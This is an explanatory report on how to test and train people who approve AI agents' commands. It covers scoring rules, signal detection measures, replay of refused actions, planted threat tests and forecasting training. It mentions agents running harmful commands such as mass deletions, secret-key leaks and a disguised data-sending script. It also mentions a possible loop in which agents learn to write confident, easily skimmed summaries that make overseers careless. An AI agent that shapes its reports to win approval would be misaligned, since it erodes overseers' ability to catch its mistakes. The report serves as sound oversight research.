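The distance is zero if the range contains the true number, and lower scores are again better. The multiplier of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, where 0.1 is the share of ranges that should miss. Suppose the shop's approver predicts that the command will delete 1,150 to 1,250 rows, and it deletes 9,600. The score is 100 + 20 × 8,350 = 167,100. A colleague who said 1,200 to 10,000 would score 8,800, and someone who said "between zero and a million" would score a million. The rule therefore penalises both false precision and vagueness, and nobody has to decide in advance how wide a range may be.

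### Why rare harm distorts the score

Suppose an approver reads 200 requests and estimates the probability that each is harmful. Six are harmful, a base rate of 3%. The approver gives 60% to five of those six and to ten harmless requests, and 2% to the rest. The table compares this approver with two people who give every request the same answer without reading it.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Chance of rating a harmful request above a harmless one |
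|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0.0300 | infinite | 50% |
| Always says 3% | 0.0291 | 0.135 | 50% |
| Reads the requests | 0.0272 | 0.097 | 89% |

The approver who reads the requests found five of the six dangers, yet their Brier score is only about 7% better than if they had always predicted 3%. Nearly all requests are harmless, so anyone who gives low probabilities scores well on nearly all of them.

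The problem is partly poor calibration, meaning that the approver's probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Of the 15 requests they rated at 60%, five were harmful, or 33%. Of the 185 they rated at 2%, one was harmful, or about 0.5%. If they had rated the same two groups at 33% and 0.5%, their Brier score would have been 0.0216.

The last column of the table measures only discrimination, which is how well the approver ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, regardless of the exact probabilities given. For a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, this approver will give the harmful one the higher probability of harm 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Someone who gives every request the same probability scores 50%, the same as chance.

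The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

This approver's score is 0.0291 + 0.0055 − 0.0075 = 0.0272, allowing for rounding. Someone who always says 3% has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so their score is the base-rate uncertainty, 0.0291. An organisation that looked only at calibration would rank that person first.

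The logarithmic score in the third column is the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened). It penalises confident mistakes far more heavily, so it puts the approver 28% ahead of the person who always says 3%. The heavier penalty suits approvals, where a confident mistake can destroy a database. But a single false "0%" would score infinitely badly and outweigh a year of good forecasts, so a test would need to limit answers to, say, 1% to 99%.

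When to refuse a request depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which none of these scores measures. If approving a harmful request is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the approver should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In this example, the approver would refuse all 15 requests rated at 60%.

### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

Most approvers answer yes or no without giving probabilities. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours in scans, can separate discrimination from caution using those answers alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

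Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how far apart harmful and harmless requests look to the approver. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of harm the approver needs before refusing. Call the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses the catch rate, which is 100% minus the unsafe approval rate. Then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful refusal rate)]

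where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the approver refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. A positive c means they lean towards approving, and a negative c means they lean towards refusing.

The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides the necessary counts. With the short description, people refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. The z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so d′ is about 1.26 and c is about 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

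| Screen | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact inputs added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw more became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also readier to refuse. The greater readiness to refuse probably accounts for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. According to the formulas, if people with the short description had kept their d′ of 1.26 but become as ready to refuse as those who saw the consequence, their unsafe approval rate would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, and they would have refused 21% of harmless requests. Better discrimination accounts for the further fall to 24% and for wrongful refusals rising only to 14%.

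The rise in d′ is also less certain than the rise in readiness to reject. The 95% interval for the 0.52 increase in d′ would run from −0.02 to 1.06 if every decision were independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because each person made 12 decisions. The change in c is about four times its standard error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, argues that a more detailed record of an agent's steps also makes these models readier to reject sound work, so the effect may not be limited to people.

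Refusing more readily improved people's decisions in this experiment because half the requests were harmful and people had been too lenient. At an ordinary gate, where harmful requests are rarer, it would lead to more wrong refusals for each harmful request caught. If six of 200 requests were harmful, an approver with the rates achieved on the best screen would catch four or five of the six and wrongly refuse about 27 of the other 194.

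Small tests can produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how to test people who work with an AI assistant, uses a common correction that adds half a case to the number of refusals and a whole case to the total, for both harmful and harmless items.

This works badly when the two groups differ greatly in size. An approver who approved all 200 requests without reading them would get rates of 0.5/7 and 0.5/195, and a d′ of 1.33, which is higher than people scored in the experiment with the short description. Making the added amounts proportional to the size of each group reduces this approver's d′ to zero. A test can also avoid the problem by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

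A low d′ isn't always the approver's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether the signs of trouble are visible in time from whether the person notices them. A test could separate the two by using two screens, one with all the relevant facts and one that copies the organisation's real prompt. An approver who does well only on the full screen needs a better prompt more than training.

Confidence scores need the same care, because they can improve simply when people are right more often. Hossain and colleagues report that the Brier score of people's confidence improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the consequence statement, and describe people as better calibrated with the statement than with the log. But people were also right more often with the statement than with the short description. Someone who always gave the same confidence, equal to their group's accuracy,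 would have scored 0.216 with the short description and 0.155 with the statement. So most of the improvement came from making better decisions, and only a little from knowing which decisions were good.

### What would the refused action have done?

When an action is refused, nobody can observe the effects it would have had, and the same is true of a refused building project. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which has to make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it.

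Scoring only approved requests can make an approver look much better at forecasting than they are. Suppose the approver with 200 requests refuses the 15 that they rated at 60%. The organisation can then score only the other 185, which lowers the approver's Brier score from 0.0272 to 0.0056. The score leaves out ten refusals of harmless requests and five refusals of dangerous ones.

The best remedy is replay, in which software copies the system at the moment of each request and, if the approver refuses, runs the command in the copy and records what changes. Copying used to be slow for large programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia software that copies a whole running environment, including its programs, memory, files and internal network connections. In a test with a chip-design tool, a copy took about one second, compared with 86.5 seconds for the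 earlier method. The copies share unchanged data, so keeping one for each refused request needn't use much memory.

The copy must not be able to reach real customers or suppliers. *TClone* (2026), a similar system for agents that operate a desktop, can restrict an agent's outside effects and require approval before sensitive changes become permanent.

Replay works well for the shop's deletion but poorly for a payment or an email. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that restarting a workspace and repeating its steps can give a different result because of timing, background activity or the responses of remote services. According to *Planarian* (2026), separate attempts can have separate versions of a remote service only if the service supports that, which a bank or a supplier probably wouldn't.

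For these actions, the organisation may have to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in neurological patients, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and compares predictions with experts' guesses where it is not. An approver's record should also separate these two kinds of result, because agreeing with an expert's guess is weaker evidence of skill than correctly predicting a row count.

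### Disagreement about harm

Replay can establish what an action does, but people may still disagree about whether that is harmful. Alex Wauters, a software developer, made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers about 409,000 decisions. The command that divided players most evenly displays a settings file from the user's home folder, and 45.9% approved it. The command is harmless unless the developer keeps secret keys in that file, as some do, in which case it leaks them.

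A test can avoid much of this disagreement by scoring people's predictions of an effect separately from their judgements of whether it is acceptable. The question "Will this command display a secret key?" has a definite answer once the test specifies the contents of the file the command reads. Whether displaying the key is acceptable depends on a rule, which the system's owner should write down before anyone takes the test. Separate scores also show whether an approver needs help predicting effects or applying the rules.

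Some cases will remain disputed, so the test's designers could ask several experts to judge each item independently and drop any on which they disagree. Peh and colleagues have markers refer doubtful points to the test's owner, and don't count such a point against the candidate until the owner has decided. They also treat an error as serious only if, among other conditions, someone can point to it and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. That seems a sensible standard for which mistakes should fail an approver outright.

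### How people could game the test

An approver who refuses everything catches every threat. In Wauters' game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. Counting wrongful refusals prevents people from scoring well by refusing everything, if the harmless items are hard enough. If every harmless item just lists some files, people can refuse anything that looks technical and still score well.

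*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests AI agents rather than people, deals with this by matching tasks that contain a trap with harmless "safe twins". A twin shows whether the agent avoided the trap by judgement or by refusing to act. For the shop, one item could delete inactive accounts that have linked orders, and its twin could run the same command on accounts that have none, so nobody could tell the two apart by the command's wording.

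An approver could also paste each item into an AI model and copy the answer. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy of this kind the item's "AI floor". If an item's floor is 50%, a pass is weak evidence of the person's ability, and a test needs three times as many such items to be as precise as a test that AI can't pass alone. Peh and colleagues recommend trying each item on the AI many times before using it. In about 700 simulated runs, they found that many familiar ways of making a task hard didn't stop the AI from succeeding alone.

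The simplest protection is to switch the AI off. Peh and colleagues do this after candidates submit their work, then ask short questions about what the work says or does. Approvers could similarly use their usual tools until they decide, then explain without help what the approved command will change. If the job always involves an AI assistant, a test without one would measure a skill that approvers seldom use unaided, so the organisation may want to test them both with and without the assistant.

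People may also adapt to any measure that affects their job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight quality are open to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it. For example, if longer reviews count in their favor, approvers can leave the prompt open without reading it. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because rewarding speed would favor people who send the AI's output unread.

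### Planted tests

Unlike an exam, tests planted in ordinary work show whether approvers pay attention when they don't know which requests are tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed tests as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or retraining.

The easiest method is to change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did. Each tester in that study saw just one planted command, so the study measured the group's catch rate accurately but provided almost no information about any individual tester.

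The number of tests each person needs depends on the miss rate the organisation wants to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that an approver misses fewer than 10% of harmful requests, the approver has to catch 29 in a row, because someone who misses exactly 10% would do that with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. At the same confidence level, showing a miss rate under 5% takes 59 in a row, while ten in a row shows only that the rate is below about 26%.

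Requiring approvers to catch 29 harmful requests in a row is harsh. Even an excellent approver who misses only 2% of harmful requests would fail 44% of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 tests gives the same assurance that the miss rate is below 10%, and the excellent approver would then pass about 77% of the time. But an approver who missed 24%, as the average participant did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, would have about one chance in 3,000 of catching 29 in a row. An organisation that insisted on a miss rate below 10% might therefore have no qualified approvers.

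Estimating someone's catch rate, without setting a pass mark, takes more tests. The number needed for a margin of 10 percentage points either way is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.1²

where p is the catch rate. The worst case is 50%, which gives about 96. Halving the margin to five points would take about 384.

Airports have the most experience with planted tests. Their threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener must re-examine the bag without the added image, because the bag might contain a real threat. An approval gate would likewise need to show the approver the real request after they catch the planted one.

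In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the result has consequences for the screener.

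In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 and 357 for 0.9. By the last six months, the numbers had risen to 189 and 728, and no screener saw that many. The average catch rate had risen so high that most screeners' scores were clustered near the top. Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the planted images.

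Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they did on a more realistic test, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners caught planted images more often than real items, so a 90% score on planted images doesn't mean that someone catches 90% of real threats.

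Few approvers would see enough planted tests to be scored fairly as individuals. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an approver who reviews 20 serious requests a week would see about 30 planted tests a year. That is just enough for the rule of 29 in a row, but estimating the approver's catch rate to within ten percentage points would take more than three years. Live planted tests are therefore better for tracking a whole team, and an organisation that wants to judge individuals needs a separate exam.

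The imitations also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate planted images for visible flaws, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third looked unrealistic. A planted command that names a server the company doesn't own would be unconvincing too. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) plants hazards in tests of AI agents and checks that each one refers to something the agent can reach, is plausible for the task, and would break the user's instructions if the agent followed it. All three checks would suit planted approvals.

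The tests also need to include different kinds of harmful commands, because testing approvers only on obviously destructive ones, such as commands that wipe a disk, would make them look far safer than they are. In Wauters' game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that read private files outside the task. They approved a familiar-looking "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although the game's log showed that it sent data to an outside address.

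Planted tests can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a rare letter T among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that had a known T and gave feedback, students found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If a company plants mostly dangerous deletions, its approvers may get better at noticing deletions but improve little at noticing leaks.

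Planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, and managers could use the results in ways approvers never agreed to. Telling approvers that tests occur, as the airport did, seems fair and doesn't spoil the measurement as long as they don't know which requests are tests.

### Stopping the work to ask what happens next

An approver may make the right decision for the wrong reason, such as a general dislike of long commands. To find out what an operator understands in the middle of a task, aviation researchers stop a flight simulation without warning, blank the instruments, ask the pilot about the situation, and compare the answers with the simulator's records.

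The method measures situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the method, divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is predicting what will happen next. Predicting an agent's effects is a form of projection. Hossain and colleagues designed their consequence statement to support both comprehension and projection.

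For an approver, the software could stop a recorded agent session at an approval prompt, hide the screen and ask:

- Perception: Which database is the agent connected to, the live one or the test copy?
- Comprehension: Which of the user's instructions applies to this request?
- Projection: If you approve, which tables will have fewer rows one minute from now?

Wrong answers at different levels indicate different problems. Alexey Grigorev's mistake about the state file, for example, was mainly a failure of perception, so more practice at predicting what Terraform does probably would not have prevented it.

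In a flight simulator, researchers can check a pilot's projection by letting the simulation run on. They can check an approver's prediction about an agent's command in a similar way by copying the live environment. The software can run the command in one copy while the approver answers questions about another.

Hiding the screen partly turns the exercise into a memory test. An approver who would look up the number of linked orders shouldn't lose marks for failing to remember it. One solution is to ask the perception questions with the screen hidden and the projection questions with it visible, since approvers can read the screen when they make real decisions. The interruptions also make people pay closer attention, so the results reflect approvers' ability more than their usual behavior.

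### A test battery for approvers

The following battery would take two to three hours and would be followed by planted tests at work. The numbers of forecasts and sessions are suggestions, but the number of harmful requests, 46, comes from the calculation for planted tests.

| Part | What the approver does | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Predicts the effects of 20 commands on a copy of the system, with the AI assistant off | Brier score compared with always giving the base rate, calibration, and the score for ranges |
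| Decisions | Approves or refuses 46 harmful requests and their 46 safe twins, in random order | Unsafe approval rate, wrongful refusal rate, d′ and c |
| Interruptions | Follows five recorded sessions and answers questions when they stop | Share of right answers for perception, comprehension and projection |
| Planted tests | Works normally, knowing that tests occur | The team's catch rate by type of harm, and whether it falls during long sessions |

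People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically spent 38.6 seconds on a decision when they had the full log. At that pace, the 92 decisions would take about an hour. Half of the requests in that part are harmful, so it measures whether approvers can recognise danger when they expect it. Only the planted tests measure whether approvers still look for danger when it is rare. Testing both at once, with 46 harmful requests at a base rate of 3%, would take more than 1,500 requests.

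The commands should come from the systems whose changes the person will approve. According to Peh and colleagues, research on practical tests shows that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. The organisation should replace the test items when the system changes or when the items have circulated among staff.

Each part should have its own minimum, because if the scores were averaged, an excellent forecaster could pass despite approving leaks. For decisions, the organisation might allow one unsafe approval in 46 and nine wrongful refusals in 46. The limit on refusals is close to the one-in-five limit that Wauters used. Anyone who approves the release of a secret key could fail outright. Because these limits are strict, the organisation should first give the battery to its current approvers, without consequences, to see whether anyone passes.

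That trial run could also show whether the battery measures anything useful. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with their success at finding real weapons. An organisation could do the same by checking whether people who score well on the battery catch more of the planted tests over the following months. If good forecasters catch no more than poor ones, the organisation has no reason to make approval rights depend on forecasting scores.

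## Can people be trained to forecast effects, and do they keep the skill?

Training can improve people's forecasts, but the gains are usually modest and mostly on the kind of question they practised. In the strongest experiments, less than an hour of training reduced forecasting errors by about a tenth, and trained people were still forecasting better than untrained people at the end of a nine-month tournament. Knowledge of a particular model's mistakes is more easily outdated, because the next version may make different ones.

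No published study appears to have trained people to review agents' actions and then measured whether they approved fewer harmful ones, so the evidence comes from studies of geopolitics, medicine and simpler AI systems.

### Which actions people can learn from

People become expert through experience only if they get immediate, accurate feedback, and experience can provide that only if the task is predictable, according to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*. They also need enough similar cases to see what those cases have in common. Some agent actions meet these conditions much better than others:

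| Action | Similar cases | When the outcome appears | How clear the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting database rows | Many | Within seconds | Software can count the missing rows |
| Changing server settings | Many | Minutes to days | A crash is obvious, but its cause may not be |
| Emailing customers | Many | Recipients at once, reactions over days | The recipient list is clear, the reactions less so |
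| Changing prices | Fewer | Weeks | Other events also affect sales |
| Leaking a secret key | Very few | Possibly never | A thief may use the key without anyone noticing |

Approvers often miss even the quick outcomes. After the online shop's approver allows a deletion, the agent may report only that it has finished. Harm that nobody notices also looks like success. Someone who lets an agent send raw invoice rows to an auditor and hears no complaint may conclude that such files are safe to send. Experience can therefore make approvers more confident without making them more accurate.

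Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. In one study, it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Doctors in another study gave patients a 90% chance of having pneumonia, but only about 15% had it, according to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who’s more accurate*, which attributes the gap partly to the poor feedback doctors get. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, name racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other groups with timely feedback and excellent calibration.

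These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. A doctor may deliberately overstate the chance of pneumonia because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, while a weather forecaster has no such reason to overstate the chance of rain.

People who run clinical trials get poor feedback on their forecasts and have a stake in the outcome. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they gave their own trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score for these forecasts was 0.52, about twice as bad as always answering 50%. They were better at predicting whether a trial would achieve its main scientific result, ranking a successful trial above an unsuccessful one about 77% of the time. Developers who want their agent to finish have a similar stake, so their forecasts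 may need correcting for optimism even if they can tell riskier commands from safer ones.

### Training in the forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a university-based team, recruited volunteers to forecast world events in four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. US intelligence agencies chose the questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In an experiment reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the team randomly assigned some forecasters to online training that took less than an hour. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen, to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases such as overconfidence.

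Trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year, by 10% to 12% in the first two tournaments and 6% to 7% in the last two. In the first year, the average score was 0.38 with training and 0.42 without it on a scale from 0 to 2, or 0.19 and 0.21 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so most of the error remained. The gain was about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between individual forecasters, which is large for an hour of training.

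The analysis covers 213 to 399 people a year and excludes anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. It therefore describes people willing to keep forecasting for months, so an organisation that trains all its approvers might see smaller gains.

Forecasters who returned after a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though forecasters could see their scores and rank. In the first three years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, though this may partly be because they updated their answers as news came in. An approver cannot update their prediction this way, because the action runs once they approve it.

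Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of each tournament. This is the best evidence that the skill lasts, but the forecasters were practising throughout, so it doesn't show what an approver would remember after nine months without making a forecast.

The most useful lesson may have been to find a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had used one, but better forecasters may simply have done so more often. The shop's approver could ask how many of the last 50 bulk deletions also removed rows from other tables. That would have warned them about the linked orders even if they didn't understand how the tables were connected.

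Training does not replace knowledge of the subject. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by the tournament team, reports that people who knew more about politics made better forecasts, as did those with stronger numerical and inductive reasoning. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers also caught more of the agent's defects. An organisation should probably teach approvers about its systems before teaching them about probability.

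A later test on American college football had a similar result. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of general training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. The study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the tournaments.

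### Better judgement or just less confidence?

Some training improves scores only by making people less confident. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours, which included repeated tests with feedback. The analysts estimated city populations by giving ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right number. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course, and their calibration improved by about one standard deviation after it.

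The analysts also answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. Before the course, they were right about 80% of the time but underconfident, and afterwards they were even more underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general without teaching analysts to judge when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the opposite results on the two tasks make this explanation convincing.

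A similar course could make approvers refuse more requests without making them better at recognising harmful ones, so the organisation would also have to check for requests they wrongly refused.

Feedback on individual answers has mixed results too. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, researchers randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, who each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, then ten more without feedback. On the last ten, confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback on the first 20, 12% among those who had learned whether each diagnosis was right, and 19% among those who had also learned why. Some of the gain may come from interns becoming better at diagnosis. The test followed immediately, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

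But *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found no improvement when doctors in training saw only the correct diagnosis for harder cases. They became less confident about diagnoses they had got right. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another to choose the larger of two cities and state their confidence. Some learned whether they were right each time, and others also received a score for their confidence, but neither group became better calibrated.

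One likely reason is that learning the size of one city reveals almost nothing about the next pair. A database has rules that apply repeatedly, so if the shop's approver learns that deleting an account also deletes its orders, they can use that in every later request of the same kind. Feedback should therefore include which fact approvers missed as well as their score.

### Teaching people where a model fails

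An approver might also learn from selected examples which mistakes the agent tends to make. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people practised on cases chosen to show where an AI went wrong. The researchers assumed that people judge a new case by its resemblance to earlier ones. About half of those who took the training worked out where the AI failed, and their decisions improved.

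Since half of the learners missed the pattern, later researchers tried stating it in words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and participants learned the resulting rules through examples. When asked to spot a traffic light in blurred road images, people with this training were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without it.

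The same method did not improve the scores of people answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4% with training and 75.0% without. GPT-3.5 was about 20 percentage points better than the participants on these questions, so people who correctly distrusted its answer often could not give a better one. An approver would not need a better answer, because they could refuse the command.

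Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore measured something closer to forecasting. They used the same exam questions and rules, but asked people whether they would trust the AI with each question. After the training, 18 of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the AI's failures, with a large average gain of 0.88 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same questions before and after the training, and there was no untrained group, so seeing the questions twice may explain some of the gain. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

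The rules also made participants worse at anticipating some failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some rules to questions those rules didn't fit. An approver who learns that "the agent makes mistakes with linked tables" could similarly check every command that doesn't mention a table less carefully.

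Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

- Coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors
- Error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 database requests and gets 50 wrong. Sixty of the requests involve linked tables, and it gets 20 of those wrong and 40 right. The coverage is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and the error ratio is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Stringham and colleagues treat 0.5 as high enough to teach the pattern, though they note that a lower threshold may suit high-stakes work.

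Better models may have fewer error patterns to teach. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns that met this threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2%, so someone who had learned it would still have had no warning of most of the model's errors. Both models are old and far weaker than today's agents, whose errors could be even harder to sum up in a rule.

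### What happens when the model changes

None of these three teaching studies tested whether the lessons still worked on a new model. An older experiment suggests that such lessons can do harm when the model changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people played a game in which they decided whether to accept an AI's judgement that an object was defective. They won 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, people had to learn when the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

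After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. If the new version made no new kinds of mistake, people earned more. If it failed on objects that it used to get right, they did worse than people whose AI had not improved, because they kept trusting it on those objects. They recovered, but they got feedback after every round, which few approvers get.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

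compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In simulated updates to small models that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, the new versions were more accurate overall but failed on 24% to 60% of the cases that the old ones had handled correctly. The rate is probably lower in ordinary updates, because the old versions in these simulations were trained on only 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

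Knowledge of effects should remain useful after a change of model more than knowledge of the agent's habits does. Deleting an account at the shop removes its orders whichever model wrote the command. But that knowledge goes out of date when somebody reorganises the database. The organisation can also change what the approver can do about a mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents with deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure, and finds that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. An approver who learned the job when every deletion had a backup could be dangerously relaxed about deletions after the backups stop.

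### Does overseeing agents wear the skill away?

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, but still have to step in when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. At the shop, a database administrator who used to write deletions by hand would know from experience how the tables are related, but might lose that knowledge after two years of approving an agent's deletions.

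Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in their position paper and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They ran no experiment, but some of the research they cite links long use of automation or AI to weaker skills, less critical thinking and lower vigilance. Other evidence comes from developers who said they felt distant from the code they review. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't show that they had become worse writers.

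They cite no study that tested the same people before and after months of overseeing agents. Most of their evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task. Applying it to people who approve an agent's actions is an inference, though a reasonable one for those who stop doing the underlying work.

The paper also combines problems that need different remedies. An approver who stops reading after 50 prompts is tired or bored and may read carefully again the next morning, so breaks and shorter shifts help. Rest won't help an administrator who has forgotten how the tables are linked, or a new employee who has only ever worked through an agent and may never have learned it. Both need to practise the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and regular exercises without AI, but they have not tested which of these works for approvers.

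The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, careless approvals could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make approvers more careless. Each step is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that this has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a result, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Bansal and colleagues' game gives some support to both sides, because people adapted to a new AI, but only after costly mistakes and with constant feedback.

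Airlines and nuclear plants regularly send pilots and reactor operators back to simulators to practise emergencies they may never meet at work. A simulator can repeat a rare failure, show the result at once and let an instructor explain it. Simulator training is therefore a sensible model for approvers, but they would need new exercises more often because an agent's environment changes much faster than a cockpit does.

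An organisation could test for skill loss by giving its approvers a forecasting test every three months and randomly choosing half of them to spend one day a fortnight doing the work by hand. If only the other half got worse, that would support Mitchell and colleagues' claim and one of their remedies. Requiring forecasts might itself slow the loss by making approvers keep working out what commands do, unless they copied the agent's answer.

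### A training course for approvers

The shop could build a course from its agent's past requests, replaying each one in a copy of the database to establish what the request does. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar set-up to test AI supervisors in a simulated office. The supervisor sees the task and the agent's actions so far, and must decide before each irreversible action whether to step in. It loses marks for missing a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. People could practise on the same kind of case.

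For each request, the approver would:

1. Read the prompt, with the user's instructions and the log available.
2. Predict which tables will change and by how many rows, and give a probability that the action is harmful.
3. Approve or refuse.
4. See what the command did, a score, and the fact or check that would have revealed any mistake.

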